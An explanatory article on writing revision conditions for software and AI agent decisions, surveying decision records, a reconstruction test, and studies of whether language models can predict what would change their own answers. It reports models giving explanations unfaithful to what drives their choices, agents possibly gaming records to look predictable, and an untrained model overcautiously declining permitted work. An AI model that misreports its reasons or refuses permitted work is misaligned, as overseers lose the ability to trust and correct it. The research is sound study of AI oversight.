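A program can recheck a refund because the reasons for it are a few recorded values. The reasons for choosing a database or a login system rarely take that form, so software teams usually explain such choices in prose. Many use architecture decision records (ADRs), short numbered text files stored with the code. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). According to *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Nygard coined the name but did not originate the idea of a decision log.

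Nygard had in mind a developer who joins a project and finds a decision nobody can explain. The developer can leave it alone, although circumstances may have changed, or reverse it and risk breaking something the project still needs. An architecture decision record (ADR) therefore has five parts: title, context, decision, status and consequences. A team that reverses a decision keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

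None of these parts requires the writer to state what would change the decision. Nygard expected the time to change a decision to "be clear from changes in the project's context". That works only if someone has a reason to open the old record and compare its context with the current one.

Some later formats fill the gap. MADR, another template, has an optional section where a team can add its assumptions, its confidence and when to revisit the decision (ozimmer.ch, 2022). Every record in ai-harness' *Architecture Decision Records* includes "revisit triggers". A project in the documentation of TYPO3, a web publishing system, treats an accepted record with an expired premise as a defect, and anyone who overturns part of an older decision must update that record's status in the same change.

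### Lumbroso's five-part record

Lumbroso's ORRCF convention requires a revision condition, which he calls a "falsifier". The acronym stands for the convention's five parts: options, recommendation, rationale, confidence and falsifier.

In his main example, a team must decide how a phone app will keep its users logged in. After a user logs in, the app holds a token, a piece of data that it sends to the server to prove who the user is. A thief who copies the token can pose as the user until the token expires or the server revokes it.

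| Part | Entry in the login example |
|---|---|
| Options | A: short-lived tokens that the app keeps renewing; B: long-lived tokens; C: session cookies, which the server checks against a central list on every request |
| Recommendation | A, with the name of whoever recommends it |
| Rationale | Tokens are the usual method for phone apps. B would give a thief more time. C is the simplest but suits phone apps poorly. A does not check for revocation on every request |
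| Confidence | Medium-high, because the team has never built the safeguards that detect a stolen renewal token |
| Falsifier | Security reviewers require revocation to take effect on the next request, or the team replaces the phone app with a website. In either case, C wins |

Lumbroso corrected an earlier version of this example, which based the choice of A on how often users would have to log in again. A and C both allowed seven days, so that reason could not favour either. Asking what would reverse the choice is a good way to find such errors, because the question has no answer when the reason applies equally to both options.

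### Rubber stamps and near-ties

Lumbroso argues that any reason for preferring one option to another also identifies what would defeat the preference. If the team chose A because it is building a phone app, dropping the app removes the reason. If a record includes no such condition and a reader cannot infer one from the rationale, the decision-maker either had no reason and approved a default, or had a reason and did not disclose it. The reader then cannot distinguish the decision from a rubber stamp, which Lumbroso defines as an approval that would have been given whatever the content.

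He illustrates the problem with criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a ticked box if a nonviolent offender's risk score qualifies them for a recommended alternative to prison. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appears across thousands of cases, but no individual record shows why a judge chose a particular sentence. Lumbroso accepts that the study does not show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, because people can also invent reasons to justify what they have done.

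Near-equal options are a harder case for his argument. Suppose supplier B, like supplier A, had a safety certificate, could deliver by the 10th and charged $120 a valve. The agent has no reason to prefer either supplier and orders from A because A comes first in the list. The order is not a rubber stamp by Lumbroso's definition, because the agent would have chosen B if A had charged $130, even though the agent seems to have approved a default.

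The agent can still meet Lumbroso's requirement by stating a condition. If changing the order costs the equivalent of $3 a valve, it can write that the suppliers are equivalent and that it will switch if B's price falls below $117. This condition comes from the tie and the cost of switching, not from any reason to prefer A. Developers who apply the requirement should therefore let agents record a tie. If a form requires a reason for preferring A, the agent may write that A is more dependable, and a later reader would not know that the choice was arbitrary.

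The argument also works in only one direction, because an agent can approve whatever it receives and add a plausible condition afterwards. Lumbroso acknowledges this and says the advantage of a stated condition is that someone can test it.

### Four changes to the login decision

Lumbroso tests the login record against four perturbations. For each one, a reader who has only the record predicts what the model would choose.

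| Change | Prediction | Basis in the record |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Security reviewers require revocation to take effect on the next request | Switch to C | The falsifier lists this event |
| P2: The team adds a website alongside the phone app | Reopen the choice | The rationale depends on the phone app, which is no longer the only product |
| P3: The team turns out to have built the missing safeguards before | Keep A, with more confidence | This removes the doubt recorded under confidence |
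| P4: The app gets a new colour scheme | Keep A | Nothing in the record depends on colour |

P2 tests whether the reader can extend the reasoning to an event the falsifier omits, and P4 is a control. The model could also respond to P1 with a new option, such as keeping A and adding a revocation check to every request. Lumbroso would report that separately, because the model has neither switched to C nor kept A as the record describes it.

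He then replaces the falsifier with one that gives the consequences of a wrong decision instead of an event that would reveal it: "if this is wrong, we lose a week migrating authentication", and every user has to log in again. A careful reader could still make all four predictions, because the rationale mentions that C checks every request and A does not. The defect matters more to someone who has to monitor the decision, because they need a list of events to watch for and would have to extract it from the rationale.

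Lumbroso examined ten falsifiers that people or agents had written using his convention, and all ten stated the effort involved instead of a condition for revising the decision. The sample is small and comes from his own projects, but these writers had a field specifically for revision conditions. The effort estimates may also be wrong, since an agent might estimate a week of work based on how long people take, even though another agent will do it.

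Brandes found similar problems in a public system. Online platforms in the European Union must submit a statement of reasons to a database when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes used a language model to grade one statement from each of 25 platforms, then checked the grades. The form has a field for explaining why an item broke the rule, but 18 statements gave no such explanation anywhere. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Only one statement said what would lift the restriction, which was for a host to update some registration information. The form has no field for that, so the other 24 omissions are less surprising.

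### The reconstruction test

The condition an agent names for reversing a decision may be specific and plausible but have nothing to do with how the agent decides. Lumbroso therefore proposes a reconstruction test, which compares what a reader predicts from the record with what the model does.

1. After the agent has written its record, a tester picks some changes that should affect the choice and some that should not.
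2. A second reader, either a person or a model that took no part in the decision, sees only the record and one change. The reader predicts whether the choice will flip and identifies the part of the record that supports the prediction.
3. The tester gives the original brief to a fresh session of the model that wrote the record, and asks it to choose. Another fresh session gets the same brief with the change added. Neither session sees the record.
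4. The tester compares the two choices and checks whether the difference matches the prediction.

If the model could see the record, it might switch to C just to follow the falsifier, and the switch would not show that the falsifier describes how the model decides. The tester also has to use the same version of the model with the same settings, because a different model may choose for different reasons. Nobody can replay the original session, so the record has to include the brief word for word.

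The fresh runs make it harder for an agent to game the reader's predictions by writing records that lead to confident predictions but have no connection with its choices. The agent has to write conditions that match its behaviour under changes it did not foresee.

| | The model switches | The model keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader predicts a switch** | The predicted change occurs | The predicted change is absent. The model may have approved a default or invented the condition. Innocent explanation: the condition was wrong, and the model was right to ignore it |
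| **The reader predicts no switch** | An unpredicted change occurs. The model may have had a reason that it did not record. Innocent explanations: the new session lacked some context, or the model's choices vary from run to run | The choice is stable, as predicted |

Because mismatches can have these innocent explanations, Lumbroso investigates them before drawing conclusions. He pays most attention to unpredicted changes because an unrecorded reason could have caused them.

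A match can also mislead, because a model that rubber-stamps A will keep A after every change and so match every prediction of no switch. In the login example, a reader who always predicted "keep A" would be right about P3 and P4 even if the record were blank. Testers should therefore report results for the controls separately from results for changes that ought to matter.

Matches also show only that a record is faithful, not that its conditions are correct.

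Random variation is a serious problem for close decisions. Suppose the model chooses A in 90 percent of runs on the unchanged brief and C in the other 10 percent. Two runs will then differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the model is evenly split between two options, they will differ half the time. Lumbroso recommends repeating the runs and separately reporting any case in which the model does not reproduce its recorded choice. He also leaves a case out of the table if the record supports no prediction. A predicted reopening, as in P2, counts only if the tester has defined beforehand what the model would have to do.

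Nobody appears to have run the test at scale. Lumbroso had not run it on any decision, including the login example, when he published the paper, but he has more than 1,000 records from about 70 projects to run it on. Running the original brief and four changed versions five times each would take 25,000 runs for 1,000 records, which is feasible if the briefs are short. Other researchers have measured whether models can identify what would change their answers, but they used different procedures.

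### A withdrawn recommendation in a disk-space tool

Lumbroso's public example concerns a tool that frees disk space on the temporary machines GitHub provides for testing software. He discloses that he maintains the tool, and he chose the example to support his own convention.

A record dated 16 September 2026 covers whether the tool should delete the machine's swap file, which serves as extra memory. Without the swap file, a test can run out of memory and fail in ways that seem unrelated to the tool. One user needed "a couple of days" to find the cause. The record lists four options, and the one chosen is for the tool to leave the swap file alone unless the user asks otherwise.

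A first draft applied the same reasoning to another setting and recommended that the tool stop deleting a cache by default. A collaborator then read the code and found that the tool had already worked that way since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation but kept the mistake in the record, with the note "This block previously recommended flipping tool-cache. That was wrong."

Lumbroso describes this as a recommendation withdrawn on its own stated terms. The collaborator could check the recommendation because the draft stated its premise. But the premise was false from the start, so no later event triggered a revision condition. The example therefore supports writing down reasons more than it supports naming falsifiers. Lumbroso does not claim that the convention caused anyone to catch the error.

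### Expiry dates for evidence

A team that cannot say what would reverse a decision can still decide how long to trust the evidence for it. In *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) propose giving every piece of evidence an expiry date. They argue that this matters more as AI coding assistants make decisions faster than teams can check them.

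Each piece of evidence gets a reliability score between 0 and 1, which drops to 0.1 when the evidence expires. A decision's score is the lowest score among its evidence. Suppose a team chooses the Redis database based on a speed test (0.95), a traffic forecast (0.70) and the supplier's documentation (0.90). The decision scores 0.70, so the team knows to improve the forecast first. An average would give 0.85 and hide the weakness. If the speed test expires, the decision's score falls to 0.1 and the team gets an alert. It then has to repeat the test, record a reason for waiting, or retire the decision.

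The rule suits a chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold. It is too strict when several independent pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as Gilda and Gilda acknowledge. A decision backed by three good speed tests would drop to 0.1 as soon as one of them expired.

The researchers reviewed 62 decisions from two of their own software projects, covering December 2025 and January 2026, to see how often evidence goes out of date.

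| Project | Lifetime assigned to evidence | Decisions | Decisions with expired evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | 60 days | 32 | 7 (22%) |
| Microservices | 45 days | 30 | 7 (23%) |

This is the basis for Gilda and Gilda's claim that 20 to 25 percent of decisions had stale evidence within two months. But they chose the lifetimes themselves, and shorter ones would have produced a higher percentage. They also count evidence as stale once its date has passed, even if the decision is still right. They acknowledge both points and say they had no independent information on when decisions became wrong.

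Gilda and Gilda's most useful finding is that developers had discovered 12 of the 14 cases during incidents or while restructuring code, and took an average of 4.2 hours to understand each stale decision. The other two went unnoticed until the audit. They add that expiry alerts would have flagged all 14, but this is true by definition because Gilda and Gilda identified the cases by expiry date.

Like the review dates in Assumption-Based Planning, expiry dates have the advantage that a program needs only a calendar to check them. But they cause many false alarms. If the facts behind a speed test change once a year on average, at a constant rate, the chance that they stay the same for 60 days is e^(−60/365), or about 85 percent, so at least that share of alerts would concern evidence that still holds. When the facts do change, the team waits about 30 days on average for the alert. A 30-day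 lifetime would halve the wait, but the team would have to check twice as often.

A revision condition can prompt a review on the day of the change if someone has thought of the right event. In one of Gilda and Gilda's examples, a speed test of Redis 6.2 expires on 15 January, and the team postpones the repeat until March because it plans to upgrade to Redis 7.2 in February. The upgrade makes the old test obsolete, so "we upgrade Redis" would have been a better trigger than the January date. The expiry date would still be useful as a backstop, in case something besides the upgrade also affected the database's speed.

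### Recording smaller choices in code

Architecture records cover a project's major decisions, but a coding model also makes many small ones without mentioning them. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, had language models list the choices in a piece of code that were not settled by the user's request. For example, a model asked for a login system might decide to keep the list of active sessions in memory instead of in a database. The record for each choice describes it and gives the reason, the alternatives, and the lines of code that depend on it.

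Wu tested this on 180 programming tasks with 676 such choices. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and two developers checked its entries for 30 of the tasks. The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816 when an answer only had to be of the right kind, such as a choice about error handling, and 0.66 when it had to describe the same choice as the reference list. A program that read only the code comments scored 0.225 and 0.079 on the same two measures. The models tested are older, so current ones may do better.

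The user can then change one choice, and the system rewrites only the lines linked to it. Wu measured how much of the code changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The targeted method scored 0.244, compared with 0.306 when a model edited the whole program and 0.549 when it wrote the program again. But only 83.3 percent of the targeted revisions compiled, against 100 percent for the other methods. Most failures occurred because the change invalidated another choice that the system left unchanged.

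AssumptionMiner helps with hidden dependencies, but its records list alternatives without the conditions for switching to them. For example, a record might read "Sessions are in memory; the alternative is a database." The model could add "switch if the service has to run on more than one server", since each server would then have its own list of sessions.

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes putting such information in Git commit messages, the notes that developers attach to each code change. Labelled lines record constraints, rejected options, confidence and instructions for whoever edits the code next. In one example, a developer changes how a program handles expired logins. The commit message lists a constraint, that the login service cannot report whether a token is still valid, and a rejected option, longer-lived tokens, which would violate security policy. A reader can infer that the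 decision should be revisited if the service adds the missing feature or the policy changes.

The commit message stays attached to the code it explains, and Stetsenko counts its permanence as an advantage. Permanence makes it harder to rewrite reasons with hindsight, but it also prevents anyone from marking an old message as superseded, a step Nygard's format requires. A later agent may therefore read a constraint without finding the commit that removed it. Stetsenko proposes a command to list constraints that may be out of date.

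Stetsenko reports no measurements of whether Lore helps. The proposed trial would give the same project to two teams for six months, one using Lore and the other using ordinary commit messages. It would compare, among other things, how often agents suggest approaches that their team has already rejected. With only one team in each group, any difference could come from the teams rather than from Lore.

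## Tests of whether models know what would change their answers

A language model's training data contain many good reasons for choosing a supplier, so the model is likely to write "A's certificate lapses" as a revision condition whether or not the certificate influenced its choice.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with what seemed to drive them. Four small models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most. From each model's earlier choices, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80 percent of new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the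 one with the largest estimated effect only 61 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimated weights, which predicted a fifth of the choices incorrectly.

### Changing a fact and asking again

A more direct check is to change the fact the model named and see whether its answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to explain a mistake by Google's Gemma 3. The model had read a program with a function whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It said that the function, given 10 and 2, returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. The researchers found that the parameter names had misled the model. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the calculation alone, the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

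The tester has to ask the changed question in a fresh session, as in Lumbroso's reconstruction test. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that keeping the first answer and the request to reverse it in the model's context significantly affected how models answered the examples they had altered.

### Three tables small enough to try every input

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Harry Mayne and six colleagues tested whether models could find the exact point at which their answers change. They asked seven models to make predictions from three tables:

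- whether an American earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 rows)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 rows)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 rows)

Each table contained every combination of the permitted values. The researchers collected each model's answer for every row, so they knew exactly where its answers switched. They compared each model only with itself, so its predictions did not have to be accurate.

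After each prediction, the model had to revise the row so that its prediction would have been the opposite. The researchers then looked up the answer that the model had given, in a separate session, for the revised row. The revision was valid if that answer was the opposite of the original prediction.

To measure minimality, they needed a distance between rows. They used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each column by that column's range and averages the results over the *p* columns:

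d(x, y) = (1/p) × Σ |x_k − y_k| / range_k

The excess distance of a valid revision is its distance from the original row minus the original row's distance to the nearest row that flips the answer. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, and the nearest row with the opposite answer is a 34-year-old with the same degree. Ages run from 17 to 96, so that row is (4/79)/2, or about 0.025, away. If the model changes the age to 45, the revision is 0.095 away and its excess distance is 0.07, or 7 percent of the table's span. If the model changes the age to 32, the revision is invalid because the answer doesn't flip.

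In one prompt, the researchers asked for any revision that would reverse the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. With the first prompt, 78 to 100 percent of revisions were valid, depending on the model and the table, but they went far past the threshold. With the second, most revisions were invalid, but the valid ones were close to the threshold.

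| Model | Overshoot when asked for any change: income / houses / heart (% of span) | Valid when asked for the smallest change: income / houses / heart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 / 32 / 19 | 50 / 15 / 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 / 41 / 30 | 15 / 10 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11 / 35 / 41 | 11 / 13 / 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 / 30 / 30 | 10 / 21 / 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11 / 37 / 47 | 67 / 18 / 23 |
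| GPT-4.1 | 15 / 38 / 34 | 52 / 19 / 19 |
| o3 | 16 / 42 / 50 | 50 / 40 / 32 |
| Average | 13 / 36 / 36 | 36 / 20 / 27 |

On the income table, average validity fell from 97 percent when models were asked for any change to 36 percent when they were asked for the smallest. Models found the nearest row that would flip their answer in only 3 percent of cases with the first prompt and 15 percent with the second. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it often overshot, proposing the largest house in the table 46 percent of the time.

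The researchers looked for simpler explanations. Rewording each request in 20 ways made little difference to Llama's results. Llama's answers were also stable enough to have a threshold, since 91 percent of its invalid revisions on the income table stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic was not the problem for o3, which correctly picked the nearest of four rows in all 1,000 trials.

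A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the text never addressed what the model would answer for the revised row, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling the model to imagine seeing each candidate row in a new session raised its validity on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

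### Conditions that fire too late or too early

Suppose the agent buying valves would switch to supplier B once B's price fell below $90. When asked what would change its decision, it might name a price as low as $40. If B's price then dropped to $60, the stated condition would not trigger, and the factory would overpay by $6,000 on 200 valves without any warning.

When asked for the smallest change that would make it switch, the agent might write "B's price falls below $97." This condition triggers an unnecessary review at $96, when the order should not change, and the agent keeps A. That is usually the less harmful mistake, provided the agent does not abandon sound decisions when it reconsiders them, as some small models did in the watch-condition tests. But the agent also has to set a new threshold after the review, because the old condition has already been met and may not trigger another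 review when B's price drops to $85.

A developer can avoid both errors by measuring the threshold instead of asking the agent for it. The developer starts with a range of $0 to $100 for B's price and repeats the purchase in a fresh session with the price set to the midpoint. The agent's choice of supplier shows which half of the range contains the threshold, and the developer repeats the test on that half. Seven runs locate the threshold to within a dollar, as long as the agent answers consistently and switches only once as the price falls. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can run the changed prompt instead of asking for a prediction. This works only for facts that someone has thought to vary.

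### Later tests of the same ability

Nobody appears to have repeated the table experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), tested ten older Llama and Qwen models. It asked each model to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse its own judgement, such as whether a film review was positive. The largest Llama model succeeded on 82 to 96 percent of reviews, depending on the prompt, and the smallest on 3 to 6 percent. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

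These success rates are much higher than those for the smallest changes in the tables, but the task is easier in one respect, because a word like "dull" has an obvious opposite, while nothing in a row about a 30-year-old shows that the answer switches at 34. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not tell how far an edit overshot, because nobody can try every possible text. In their sample exchange, the edit replaces every criticism in the review with praise.

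One prompt in the study made the model list the words behind its judgement before editing them. The edits became smaller and usually more closely matched the evidence that human readers had marked, but they did not reliably change the model's answer more often. On reviews, the success rate fell from 94 to 83 percent for the largest Qwen model and rose from 80 to 94 percent for a mid-sized Llama model. If developers have an agent list its reasons and then derive conditions from them, the conditions may therefore look better without being more faithful.

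*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) includes a test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 tasks. In each task, the model saw labelled points on a plane, predicted the labels of new points and described the rule it was using. Its predictions largely fitted the data in ten tasks, but in four of those, the rule it described would have produced a different boundary.

### The case for self-explanations

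Harry Mayne also led a study with a more favourable result, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict a model's answer to a changed question. The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
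2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in no more than two features. (They built the moral dilemmas in the study separately.)
3. Another language model sees the first question, the answer and the new case, and predicts what the original model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the new case, and the researchers score both predictions.

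They used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictor models. Their main measure is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Explanations helped most on diabetes predictions (43 percent) and least on moral dilemmas (6 percent).

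Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one that reveals nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. They take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders cannot see. But the other model's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, so a supervisor who wants to predict an agent's behavior could get most of the same help from a different model.

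Some explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9 percent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A revision condition based on that principle would have left out the sex of the people in the car's path, which was what changed the decision.

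Random variation explains only part of the shortfall. No explanation can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently, so the researchers estimated the highest possible gain for two models. It was 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but both achieved only about 35 percent.

### Which explanations help, and whom

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that explanations helped people predict a model's answers much less than they helped language models. The study used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of the questions, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent and their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. A supervisor who reads an agent's reasons may similarly become much surer of what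 the agent will do without predicting it much better.

The participants' comments help explain this. One explanation held only "if all conditions align", and the altered question changed a condition. The explanation gave reasons for the first answer but did not cover that change, so the participant could not tell what the model would do. An agent that records only its reasons can leave a supervisor in the same position.

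A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared types of explanation. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
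|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The single most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A separate program found the influential sentences and words by altering the passage and checking how the answer changed. Measuring what affects a model therefore helped more than asking it for reasons afterwards, which is also when an agent would normally write its revision conditions. It is harder to tell why step-by-step reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning still added 18.2 points on average when used to predict the other two models' answers, so most of its value was not specific to Llama. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning discusses the subject of the follow-up question, so it may have helped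 the predictor work out the answer directly. Their January study, which used different questions, found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning.

A general weakness of this kind of test is that the predictor may be able to solve the task without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets the predictors scored above 70 percent when they knew only the task and the category names, and explanations added little. When the researchers hid the category names, the highest-scoring "explanation" was one that revealed them. Measuring the gain over a predictor without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, accounts for what the predictor can solve alone, but it still rewards explanations that reveal the category names.

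### Why the results differ

The table experiment requires more exact knowledge than the positive case. To name the smallest change, a model has to know that its answer switches at age 34, not 38. To help a predictor, it may only need to write that older people tend to earn more. Mayne and colleagues also grouped ages and other numbers into broad bands, so their predictors seldom needed an exact threshold. An agent could likewise be right that B's price matters to its choice but wrong about the $90 figure.

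The two studies also use different standards of success. In the table experiment the target was 100 percent, so the models failed when they gave valid smallest changes 36 percent of the time on income. The later study compared explanations with no explanation, so its best explanations count as a success even though they achieved only 36.5 percent of the possible improvement.

The difficulty of the changes also differed between the studies. When a model is asked for the smallest change that would alter its answer, the revised case lies close to its threshold, so a slight misjudgement makes the revision invalid. The later study used cases from existing datasets, many of which may have been far from any threshold. The two studies had no models in common, so some of the difference could also be due to progress between 2025 and 2026. Within the table experiment, though, generally stronger models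 did not do consistently better.

The results give more reason to trust a model about which facts matter to its choice than about how much those facts would have to change to alter it. For the valve order, a developer could let the agent name B's price as a dependency, then calculate the threshold or find it through repeated runs.

### Conditions written before the world changes

In these experiments, researchers alter a question or ask a related one, and the new question presents all the relevant facts together. An agent with a pending order may instead have to recognise the relevant fact in a notice about a dock strike. None of the experiments has a model record a revision condition and later face a real change.

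The table experiment also gives the model a complete list of what can change. A model revising a row about a house can alter only four things, so there is no unlisted factor for it to overlook. The valve agent has no such list and could leave out the port. Validity and minimality apply only to the changes a model names, so they don't measure whether it missed any.

To measure coverage, researchers could have an agent make a purchase and record the conditions for revisiting it, then ask people who have not seen those conditions to invent later developments. For each development, the agent would make the choice again in several fresh sessions, to allow for random variation. The researchers could then count how many of the developments that changed the choice would have triggered a recorded condition. Judging whether those changes were right would require a separate standard, such as the total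 cost of the valves.

The developer may replace the model while some of its decisions are still in effect. A condition that accurately described what would change the old model's decision might be wrong for the new one. The developer would have to repeat the tests after each replacement, or have the new model review those decisions and write its own conditions.

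## Fine-tuning agents to withdraw actions whose support has failed

An agent can have a complete list of what its plan depends on and still continue with the plan after one of those dependencies fails. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained a small language model to respond correctly when this happens. The agent receives the list of dependencies, so the study covers acting on revision conditions but not writing them.

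Abouzahra calls the goal selective withdrawal. When a dependency fails, the agent should suspend the actions that have lost their support, carry on with the rest, and resume a suspended action only once someone has repaired whatever blocked it. Suppose that the agent buying valves has three actions ready on the 4th:

- Pay supplier A, which requires A's certificate to be valid.
- Insure the new machine, which requires either A's certificate or a test report from an independent laboratory. The factory has both.
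- Order gaskets from another company.

If A's certificate lapses, the agent should suspend the payment but go ahead with the insurance and the gaskets. If A renews the certificate on the 6th, the agent should resume the payment, unless the finance department has meanwhile revoked its authority to spend. The insurance is the hardest of the three to get right, because the agent has to notice that the failed requirement had an alternative. (Doyle's truth maintenance system keeps a conclusion in such cases because one valid justification is enough.)

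### A simulated purchasing office

The training and tests use NAQD-Env, a simulated environment that Abouzahra (2026) describes in *NAQD Env*. Each scenario lists facts, permissions, restrictions, prepared actions with their dependencies, and the policy to follow. Events then arrive one at a time, and at every step the model assigns one of eight options to each action, without running any of them.

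| Option | When the policy calls for it |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Every requirement holds |
| Verify | Evidence is inadequate, but the agent can ask for a check |
| Ask permission | A required permission is missing |
| Escalate | Evidence is beyond recovery, and the action is external or irreversible |
| Narrow | Only a safe, partial version of the action is acceptable |
| Decline | A safety rule or a revoked permission rules out the action from the start |
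| Withdraw | A later event blocks the action |
| Resume | Someone has just repaired the last thing blocking a withdrawn action |

Events can correct a fact, revoke a permission, order a stop or repair an earlier problem, and each has a label showing whether it is authentic. Under the policy, the agent has to obey a stop or a revocation even if the source is doubtful, but no unauthenticated message can give the agent more authority. If it receives an unauthenticated note that a manager has approved a purchase, it should keep its plans unchanged and report the note. One drawback, which Abouzahra did not measure, is that anyone could halt the agent's work with a fake stop order.

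A repair must name the event it repairs, and new evidence cannot restore a revoked permission. When several rules apply to an action, the reference policy ranks current blocking events first, followed by safety, permission, evidence and forbidden combinations. A program can therefore work out the correct option for every action at every step. A model's agreement with the reference policy is the share of its choices that match these correct options.

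### Two curricula and three prompts

Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, on 3,000 purchasing scenarios. The scenarios produced more than 12,000 examples, each with the situation at one step and the correct options. Each training run took about three and a half hours on a single graphics card.

There were two versions of the training scenarios, or curricula.

| Share of the 3,000 scenarios | Original | Enriched |
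|---|---|---|
| An action has an alternative source of support that survives | 0% | 18% |
| Someone revokes a permission from which another derives | 0% | 29% |
| An action needs narrowing at the start | 12% | 25% |
| A repair arrives | 55% | 40% |
| The policy forbids a combination of actions | 0% | 0% |

Three models were trained on the enriched curriculum, with the same situations and correct answers but different prompts. All the prompts contained the full policy and worked examples. The first model's prompts contained nothing else, the second's added a checklist to apply to each action, and the third's added the same checklist under the name "NAQD procedure". A fourth model was trained on the original curriculum with the named checklist.

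Abouzahra tested these models and three untrained ones on 150 new scenarios of the kinds used in training and 200 with structures held out of training. Agreement was 0.45 to 0.63 for the untrained models and 0.77 to 0.92 for the trained ones. Recall, the share of necessary withdrawals that a model made, was at most 0.06 for the untrained models and 0.46 to 0.86 for the trained ones. The table covers 100 of the held-out scenarios, which involve alternative support, delegated permissions and forbidden combinations. A proposal counts as unsafe if carrying it out would break the policy.

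| Model | Agreement | Necessary withdrawals made | Scenarios with an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 0.54 | 6 of 188 | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 0.57 | 11 of 188 | 31% |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 0.63 | 0 of 188 | 83% |
| Original curriculum | 0.79 | 88 of 188 | 63% |
| Enriched, no checklist | 0.88 | 125 of 188 | 31% |
| Enriched, checklist | 0.88 | 138 of 188 | 19% |
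| Enriched, named checklist | 0.92 | 161 of 188 | 30% |

The untrained Qwen 3B and Llama models mostly carried on with blocked actions, while the untrained Qwen 7B often asked for a check or declined. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which tests small models on logic problems with edited premises, describes similar failures as "clinging to stale commitments" and "collapsing into uncertainty". Qwen 7B's caution gave it about the same rate of unsafe proposals as two of the enriched models, but it got less done. It scored 1.83 for useful work, compared with 2.60 for the model trained with the named checklist.

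Unsafe proposals were still common after training. The model with the highest agreement made at least one unsafe proposal in 39 percent of scenarios of familiar kinds, 30 percent of those in the table and 53 percent of the most complex ones. A scenario contains many choices, so a model can get most of them right and still propose a payment it should have suspended.

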